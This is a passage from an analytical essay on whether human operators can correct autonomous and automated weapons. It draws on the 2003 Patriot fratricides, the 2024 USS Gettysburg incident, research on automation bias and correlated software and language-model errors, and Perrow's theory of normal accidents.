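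Autonomous weapons have no established counterpart to a soldier's refusal. Designers can program a weapon to reject certain orders, such as an attack on its own base, but only those they have thought of. The gunner who stops when he sees raised hands judges that his orders no longer serve their purpose. Heller himself insists that autonomous weapons don't decide anything and only execute the targeting rules people have given them. If so, a weapon with a bad rule is like a person making a mistake in Reason's sense, because everything goes to plan and nothing in the weapon conflicts with the plan. Soldiers often follow bad rules too, but a soldier has at least some chance of objecting before he fires.

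## Whether a human operator can correct the machine

If a machine can't detect its own errors, the obvious remedy is to have a person detect them. The person either approves each attack or watches the weapon and stops it when it errs.

To correct the machine, the operator needs some information from another source, or his screen will just repeat the machine's error. He also needs enough time to use that information, the skill to judge an unusual case, and a way of stopping the weapon that works and that he understands. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait shot down two friendly aircraft even though trained people were at the controls.

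### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) dates the first loss to 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, though other accounts give 24 March. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The battery's computer identified hostile missiles partly by how they flew, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have. A descending Tornado met those criteria. The crew had about one minute to decide. They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, queried the target electronically, got no reply and fired.

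Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before the flight and found it working. The airmen could have followed a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but only if they had known that theirs had failed. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

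The crew queried the Tornado and received no IFF reply. This check added less than it seemed to, because the computer already used a missing reply as one of the characteristics for classifying an object as a missile.

The British inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the crew had followed its rules of engagement, and the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, a delay could have killed the crew.

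### The Hornet

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the Patriot batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the Army's study of the human errors behind the shootdowns.

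According to Hawley, on 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, found a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet instead, and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

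The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from the US Central Command. In this version, a battery's crew mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command centre, whose crew made the same mistake. Seconds later, the crew of a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that their battery was its target. The reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how anyone could confuse a plane with a much faster missile.

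Hawley's version is probably closer to the truth, because a false track would account for what Central Command did not explain. But he was writing years later, and the two accounts contradict each other on whether anyone meant to fire.

The second battery's report reassured people more than it should have. The same interference or the same aircraft probably misled both batteries, so the second report added almost no evidence that the first was correct.

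The Patriot also lets operators abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't done so, although Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and that the board had judged the director in hindsight. An officer who doesn't expect his order to launch an interceptor is less likely to notice that he should abort one.

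People had noticed an error and introduced the standby rule within days to correct it. But the rule gave an ordinary order a second meaning, which the officer who issued the order had not intended.

### Two ways to count the errors

The Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under their protection. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so there was about one such shootdown per 20,500 sorties.

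The lower rate measures how much danger the Patriot adds to a flight, which matters to a commander. An operator deciding whether to believe the symbol on his screen should care more about the higher rate, which measures how often the batteries were wrong when they fired. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With only nine real missiles, keeping wrong engagements to one in 100 would have meant shooting down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights, so the batteries would have had to be 22 times as reliable per flight as they were.

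Two errors are too few to estimate the error share precisely. Even if each engagement were an independent trial, the data would fit a true share anywhere between about 2 and 50 per cent. The general problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. The Defense Science Board points out that with some 60 batteries and so many flights, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

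The Defense Science Board also found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. The Army had taught its crews to trust the software because they would have little choice in such an attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

### Why crews believe the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Even diligent and intelligent operators can develop it. If a system's recommendations are right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who approves all of them is wrong only once in 1,000. Checking each one carefully takes time and effort, finds no error in 999 cases, and may delay a shot that the operator's unit needed.

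Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their first answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested, and asked participants about their knowledge and experience of AI.

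People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Difficulty, confidence and the description of the system's testing also mattered. The participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the results don't show how often a trained crew would accept a wrong label. But they are a reason to doubt that a short introductory course on an AI system makes its users more careful, and it might make them less careful.

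Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well enough to program. Operators are left with the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens, and operators lose the practice they need to take over because the machine does the routine work. When they have to step in, conditions are likely to be abnormal, and they may need more skill than before.

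Her argument implies that making a weapon more reliable can make its operator worse at correcting it, because an operator who rarely sees the system fail has less experience of failure and less reason to expect it. Total accidents may still fall, since fewer errors reach the operator, but he may catch a smaller share of those that do.

Hawley writes that the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept risks that they wouldn't accept elsewhere. The Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where it is harder to tell what an aircraft is. Early studies found its automatic mode too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against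 Scud missiles, which flew too fast for closer human control to be practical. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the automatic mode, and it then cut its crews' training and experience level.

Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this would cause trouble. In 2004 a general asked his laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." By then, crews had learned rote drills and had little practice questioning the system. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the official procedure.

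After the shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training much, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

Crew error is only part of the cause. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. Its four cases include the Patriot shootdowns, the Vincennes and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. A confusing display or an overly broad missile category, introduced during development, can make an operator's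 mistake likely.

The Defense Science Board and Hawley disagree about the remedy. The Board wanted more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Hawley supports better training but doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, because they can't stay alert for long enough or understand well enough what is happening. UNIDIR similarly cites aerospace research in which more autonomy sometimes increased operators' mental workload and left them less aware of the situation.

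The two positions are compatible if "more control" means giving the operator something to do throughout an engagement, such as deciding which objects the system may consider as targets, but they conflict if it means adding a button to approve the result. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision on whether to fire.

### Eighty-three seconds

Even a skilled and sceptical operator needs time. If a missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away, it will arrive in about 83 seconds (25,000 / 300).

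The crew can't use all of that. Suppose also that the ship has to intercept the missile at least 5 kilometres away, that its interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and that the radar and computer need ten seconds to establish a track and classify it. The time left for people is

(25,000 − 5,000) / 300 − 5,000 / 1,000 − 10 ≈ 52 seconds.

In those 52 seconds the operator has to notice the alert, understand it, check for a friendly aircraft, decide and act. If understanding the display takes 10 seconds and a radio call to another unit takes 30, he has 12 seconds left, which is not enough for a second call if nobody answers the first.

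The same assumptions give much less time against faster missiles.

| Missile speed (metres per second) | Time until impact | Time left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 600 | 42 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 900 | 28 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1,200 | 21 seconds | 2 seconds |

When a missile approaches at 900 metres per second, an operator might have time to confirm that the computer has issued an alert, but hardly to check whether the alert is correct. Scharre calls such an arrangement the "illusion of control", giving the example of a passenger who is expected to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic. The problem is worse when several missiles arrive at once, since an operator who has to judge five of the slower missiles within the same 52 seconds has about ten seconds for each.

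Doubling the detection range more than doubles the time left for people, because the fixed steps take no longer than before. If the 300-metre-per-second missile appears at 50 kilometres instead of 25, that time rises from 52 to 135 seconds. A link to a distant radar could therefore improve human control more than a faster approval screen would.

The time limit is mostly a problem in defence, where something is coming at the people who have to decide. A drone looking for parked tanks can usually circle while its operator examines the picture or asks where friendly troops are. Its battery and radio link limit how long it can wait, and a tank may drive off, but missing a tank rarely does as much harm as letting a missile hit a ship. If an army gives the drone's operator only five seconds, it has usually chosen to, perhaps so that each operator can handle more drones.

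### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two airmen had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

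The captain decided to shoot, so the attack was not autonomous, but it is a recent test of what a human decision-maker can do when his machines give him wrong information. The Gettysburg's IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both failed repeatedly during the deployment. Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead was having problems with its radar.

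Without a warning that the IFF had failed, the crew could easily take a missing friendly reply as evidence of an enemy. People on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The crew had several possible sources of information, but equipment faults and a shared false belief had weakened them at the same time.

The Navy still held the captain responsible. Investigators found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had poor awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that the decision was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too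 little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means subordinates keep speaking up when they think their commander is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer, who was outside the cruiser's control room, saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. This was the first sign of trouble for the group's staff. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer on watch for the group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two shots were about a minute apart, so an order after five minutes was too late to prevent the second, and even a prompt one might have been. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease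 fire.

This supports critics who say that soldiers are poor safeguards, but it gives little support for removing them, because the software would have had the same faulty IFF and missing data. Forbidding it to fire at any object whose IFF status was uncertain might have saved both jets, but might also have let a Houthi missile through. The Navy evidently concluded that both the crew and the software were at fault, since it has changed its training and spent more than $55 million addressing faults in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg shares with many other ships.

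### Stopping after the first error

The case for keeping a person in control is stronger if their job is to limit harm. Scharre accepts that a supervisor may notice a failure only after it has happened. He calls the supervisor a fail-safe, someone who stops the failure from continuing.

The Patriot made two errors, each of which destroyed one aircraft, and both times people intervened rather than let the system carry on in the same way. After the Tornado was shot down, they put the launchers on standby. After the Hornet was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. No Patriot fired again during the invasion.

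But commanders made these corrections between engagements, after learning that an aircraft was missing. The operators at the consoles had not corrected either error in time. To limit harm in this way, an army needs a weapon that stops often enough for news of a mistake to arrive, and somebody with the authority to keep it switched off. Requiring somebody to approve each shot provides such a pause, but so would a weapon that fired once and then waited.

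The restriction also effectively took the Patriot out of the war, Hawley writes, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the Air Force to approve a shot. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. If there had been, this overcorrection might have led to deaths. He also warns that operators can trust automation too little. In a mass missile attack, a crew that insists on checking every target may be overwhelmed.

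C-RAM, the base defence gun, suggests a better division of work. The machine aims, which no person could do fast enough, and holds fire near the friendly aircraft it tracks, but a human operator still approves each shot. The operator can't usefully check the aiming, but he can check whether an aircraft is in the way, perhaps one the system isn't tracking. This question is narrow enough that he may be able to answer it in a few seconds. The check is most useful if he can see or hear the air traffic directly. If he looks only at the tracks the gun uses, the check will fail whenever those tracks are wrong.

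### When the operator is only nominal

American rules have for decades required "positive human control" of systems such as the Patriot. Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that developers and users sometimes treat little more than "a warm body" at the controls as enough. Scharre similarly cautions that the safety advantage of semi-autonomous weapons depends on the operator having enough information to make an informed decision and not approving shots as a formality.

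An operator may be able to correct a weapon at one stage of an attack but not at the next. The pilot of a Ukrainian drone with last-mile guidance sees live video before he marks a target, so he can notice that what looked like a truck is an ambulance. If jamming then cuts the link and the software switches to the vehicle beside the one he marked, he can do nothing. An officer who approves a list of coordinates without seeing any pictures is less able to catch errors from the start, even if he has an hour to think. He could ask where the coordinates came from, but rereading them won't show him that one belongs to a church.

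An operator's approval rate is a poor guide to whether he is checking the machine's recommendations. He may approve all 1,000 because the machine was right every time, or reject ten and choose the wrong ten. A commander can learn more by putting known errors into exercises, without telling the crew which they are, and counting how many it catches. Suppose a crew catches 18 of 20 obvious errors, such as an object classified as a missile but flying at the speed of a helicopter, but only two of 20 in which a friendly aircraft has lost its IFF and is descending towards the battery. The crew would catch half the errors overall but would rarely catch the kind that destroyed the Tornado.

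## Damage before correction and faults shared by a whole fleet

A crew that fails to prevent the first wrong attack may still prevent the second, so the harm depends partly on how much damage a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could do before someone takes corrective action. Scharre calls this the weapon's damage potential. It depends on how hazardous each attack is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how large an area it can reach. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

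Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one captures most of this:

D = h × min(r × T, M)

Here *h* is the harm done by an average wrong attack, *r* the number of wrong attacks per hour, *T* the number of hours until someone corrects the weapon or it stops by itself, and *M* the number of shots it carries. A larger area raises *r* because the weapon comes across more things it could mistake for targets.

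Suppose a drone carries six missiles, fires one per attack and makes two wrong attacks an hour. Over an eight-hour flight it would make 16 wrong attacks at that rate, but it runs out of missiles after six, three hours in. A supervisor has to step in before then to prevent even one of them.

The formula leaves out weapons that have stopped obeying commands but are not firing. John Borrie of UNIDIR told Scharre that such a weapon would be like a mad guard dog. Troops would have to avoid the area it patrols, as they would a minefield.

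### Four weapons with the same flaw

Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. Two exist, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, and two are hypothetical drones that launch missiles and return to base. He supposes that all four use the same seeker and targeting software, and that the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets it can attack | How people can limit the harm |
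|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | One | Fire no more missiles |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, though they may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval | Hours | As many as the operator approves | Refuse the next target |
| Drone that does not ask | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Keep it on the ground after it returns |

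A crew fires a HARM at a known or likely radar. The missile can hit something else only if another object that it mistakes for a radar is in its field of view during the short time its seeker is on. The Harpy flies at least 33 times as long and searches a wide area, and its operators need to know only roughly where radars might be.

Neither the HARM nor the Harpy can destroy more than one wrong target, so Scharre's conclusion that the Harpy has the higher damage potential is not quite right by his own definition. The Harpy is, however, more likely to find a wrong target. Suppose each weapon comes across an object it would wrongly attack once every ten hours on average. The chance of this happening during a flight of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.1 × t), which is about 0.7 per cent for the HARM and 22 per cent for the Harpy. The real gap would be wider, since the Harpy also searches more ground.

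The drone that does not ask for approval increases both the probability of an accident and the damage. With four missiles and 24 hours in the air, it would make a little over two wrong attacks per flight on average, and could make four. The drone that asks finds the same objects, but its operator can refuse each one, and can stop approving shots if a missile goes astray. If he approves every target the software marks, as Patriot crews had learned to do, the two drones are equally dangerous.

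A commander might also launch the drones in situations where he would not launch a Harpy. A Harpy can't come back, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A drone that returns could patrol a border during a crisis. If it attacked an enemy radar before anyone had decided to fight, the attack might start a war even though the software had identified the target correctly.

### One fault in a thousand weapons

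Armies buy weapons in batches that run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the total damage that all the weapons of a type operating at one time could do.

In a common-mode failure, one cause makes several seemingly independent parts or units fail together. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the tsunami from the 2011 earthquake came over the flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators just when the plant had lost outside power. If each generator had had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 85 billion.

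Suppose an army sends out 1,000 autonomous weapons, each with a probability of 0.001 of failing during the operation. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether or not the weapons share a fault. But very different distributions of failures can have the same average.

| | Independent faults | One fully shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per operation | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
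| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 |

The two columns have the same average number of failures, but failures that happen together may do more harm than the same number spread out. An army can withstand one wrong strike per operation, but a thousand in one afternoon could wreck its own front line or draw another country into the war.

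Shared faults also give less warning. After 100 operations, an army with independent faults would have seen about 100 failures and had many chances to find their causes. With a fully shared fault, there is a 90 per cent chance that it would have seen none and would think its weapons were flawless.

Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns. If a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each weapon's failure probability, all 1,000 weapons fail together in one operation in 10,000. That is about 900 times as often as ten or more would fail in the same operation if all failures were independent.

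Weapons with identical software fail at the same moment only if they meet the same trigger together. Drones that mistake an unfamiliar harvester for a tank will fail only where there are such harvesters, and the failures may look unrelated. The F-22s over the Pacific probably failed together because they reached the date line together. Smoke along a whole front or a faulty software update could also make many weapons fail at once. An enemy who has found a signal or decoy that fools one drone can choose when to use it against all of them.

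Scharre thinks that differences between people protect armies from mass failures. One person's mistake can kill many, but he considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake. This is plausible for mistakes of individual judgement, but less so for those that come from headquarters. Bad coordinates sent American crews to a church in Serbia twice in two weeks, although each crew had its own chance to notice the church.

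### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

An army could buy several designs of weapon to reduce the risk that one fault affects them all. With ten designs of 100 weapons each, and a separate fault in each design, it would lose 100 weapons together in about one operation in 100, but would practically never lose all 1,000. It could also equip each weapon with three recognition programs from three companies and have it attack only if at least two of them agreed. Both remedies depend on separately built programs failing on different occasions.

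Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption on a program for missile defence. Students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to determine from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if it was, signal the launch of an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran them all on one million random cases and compared the 241 results each program produced per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

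Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. To check whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

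z = (K − n × P) / √(n × P × (1 − P)),

where *K* is the number of cases in which several programs failed, *n* the total number of cases, and *P* the probability of such a case if failures are independent. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. The result was 100.51.

Different programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one remembered that the angle between them can be zero but forgot that it can be 180 degrees. The researchers thought the specification was clear on these points. The common faults they analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared university does not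 explain them.

This was one small program, written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to others. They concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, go further and argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability life-critical software needs, because failures at that level are too rare to measure.

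Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test software with little human help. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

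Voting still reduced failures. The programs failed 387 times each on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The groups that had any failures averaged about 416, and no group had more than 419, so they were probably failing on nearly the same cases. Many of the programs had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting removed unusual mistakes, but it couldn't remove this one when at least two of the three programs in a group had made it.

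### Mistakes that AI models share

Evidence from language models suggests that different recognition systems may make the same errors, even though they learn from examples instead of following a specification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

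Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic design. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the case for buying from several suppliers as a safeguard.

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones presumably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

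Shared failures seem to be most common in the hardest cases. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share fell to 24 per cent. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is discouraging, because an army would want a second recognition program mainly for unusual conditions.

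*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers some support for Scharre's view that people vary more. The forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves a share

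(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

of the variance of a single forecaster's error. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 leave 85 per cent of it. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 leave 47 per cent.

None of these studies tested target recognition, and newer models may behave differently. But armies have so few pictures of an enemy's latest equipment that two suppliers may well train their programs on the same ones, leaving both with the same gaps. Two programs that use different sensors probably share fewer errors than two that use the same camera image.

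### When opposing systems react to each other

Two automated systems can also cause harm together that neither would have caused alone. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to Scharre's summary of the official report, an automated selling program began the crash by completing a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices fell rapidly.

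This explanation is still disputed. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with using high-speed trading programs to manipulate the market. An enforcement official at the futures regulator said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. Independent researchers have attributed the crash to a combination of causes. Investigators and researchers agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse, but not that legitimate trading programs caused it by themselves. If the trader did contribute, the crash is partly an example of someone exploiting predictable software, which an enemy would also try to do.

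Such a spiral can arise in a simple model. Suppose country A's system answers any hostile activity with a response 1.5 times as strong, and country B's system answers with one 0.8 times as strong. Each full round multiplies the strength of the activity by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten rounds it is 6.2 times as strong as at the start. If B's factor were 0.6, each round would multiply the strength by 0.9, and after ten rounds it would have fallen to about a third of its starting level.

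A's software is the same in both cases. A could test it for years and still not know which outcome to expect, because B keeps its own software secret. In the first case, the spiral continues even though B always answers with less force than it received. If each round takes an hour, officers on both sides have time to notice and hold back, but if each takes a second, all ten rounds are over before anyone has understood the first. Engineers use the term "tight coupling" for this lack of time and slack.

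Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that pressure to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. They distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state never meant to commit the act, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing the other side's red line. A software fault that makes a drone fire could cause accidental escalation, while an intended warning shot could cause inadvertent escalation if the other side's system treats any shot as an attack. They also note that past accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. Faster weapons could change that, but the record is a reason not to assume that every mistaken shot would lead to escalation.

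The comparison with the stock market understates the danger of war. Regulators can halt trading and exchanges can cancel trades made in error, whereas in war, as Scharre puts it, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". A hotline between the two sides helps only if they believe each other. During the false alarm of 1983, Soviet officials could have asked the Americans whether they had launched missiles, but the Americans would have said no whether or not they had.

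In other respects the comparison overstates the danger. Trading programs can react to one another many times a second, and they all trade in the same market. Drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of ammunition, so an escalating exchange between them would usually be slower and would often stop by itself. The comparison fits missile defences and electronic jamming better than it fits drones searching farmland, because missile defences and jammers can respond within seconds.

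### Repairing the whole fleet at once

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that shared faults are easier to correct. If every weapon has the same fault, engineers can repair them all with one update, as makers of self-driving cars do when they recall a fleet. Armies can't update soldiers this way, and new recruits may repeat old mistakes.

This is a good argument over a long period. Suppose that 1,000 identical drones share a fault that makes each of them attack a wrong target once every ten hours, so the fleet makes 100 wrong attacks an hour. If the army needs six hours to notice the fault and ground the drones, they make 600 wrong attacks before they are grounded and none after the repair. Suppose also that crewed weapons doing the same job make ten wrong attacks an hour and never improve. They reach 600 after 60 hours and then exceed the drones' total. The drones could therefore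 do less harm over a war that lasts for months, but they would be much more dangerous in a crisis that a few hours of wrong attacks could turn into a war.

The comparison also depends on the army finding the fault within six hours. It first has to recognise that wrong strikes in different places have the same cause, which is difficult if the weapons destroy themselves and send back no data. Scharre points out that an army can correct a fully autonomous weapon between missions, but may be unable to recall Harpies that are already in the air. Jamming can block an order to stop a drone. Delivery can be slow even after engineers have written the repair. The corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran and arrived the day after the Scud struck.

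An update can also introduce a new fault into every weapon at once. An army can reduce this risk by updating a few weapons first and watching how they perform, but the rest then keep the old fault for longer or stay out of use.

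## Whether accidents are inevitable in complex weapons

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety measures of any kind can cause new accidents. He also argued that in some systems no amount of care will prevent every serious accident. People who worry about autonomous weapons often cite him, and some extend his theory further than he did.

### Perrow's argument

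Perrow starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes, so engineers add alarms, backups and other safeguards. In a complex system, two or more small failures can interact in a way that designers did not foresee and operators were not trained for. These failures can then get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, each event leads straight to the next, and the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Adding more safeguards does not remove the risk, because each one adds parts and connections that can fail together in new ways.

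Perrow concludes that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, which he calls a normal accident or system accident. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he explains that "normal" means inescapable, not frequent. A dam doesn't qualify, because it is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, engineers can see why, even if they can't stop the water. A university doesn't qualify either, because it is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow lists weapon systems, along with nuclear and chemical plants, among the systems that have both properties.

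His model case is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. By Scharre's account, all this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

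Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. Three had happened at plants before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and more might have melted if someone who had just arrived had not seen what was wrong. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

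### What "inevitable" claims

If each use of a system has a chance *p* of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *n* uses is

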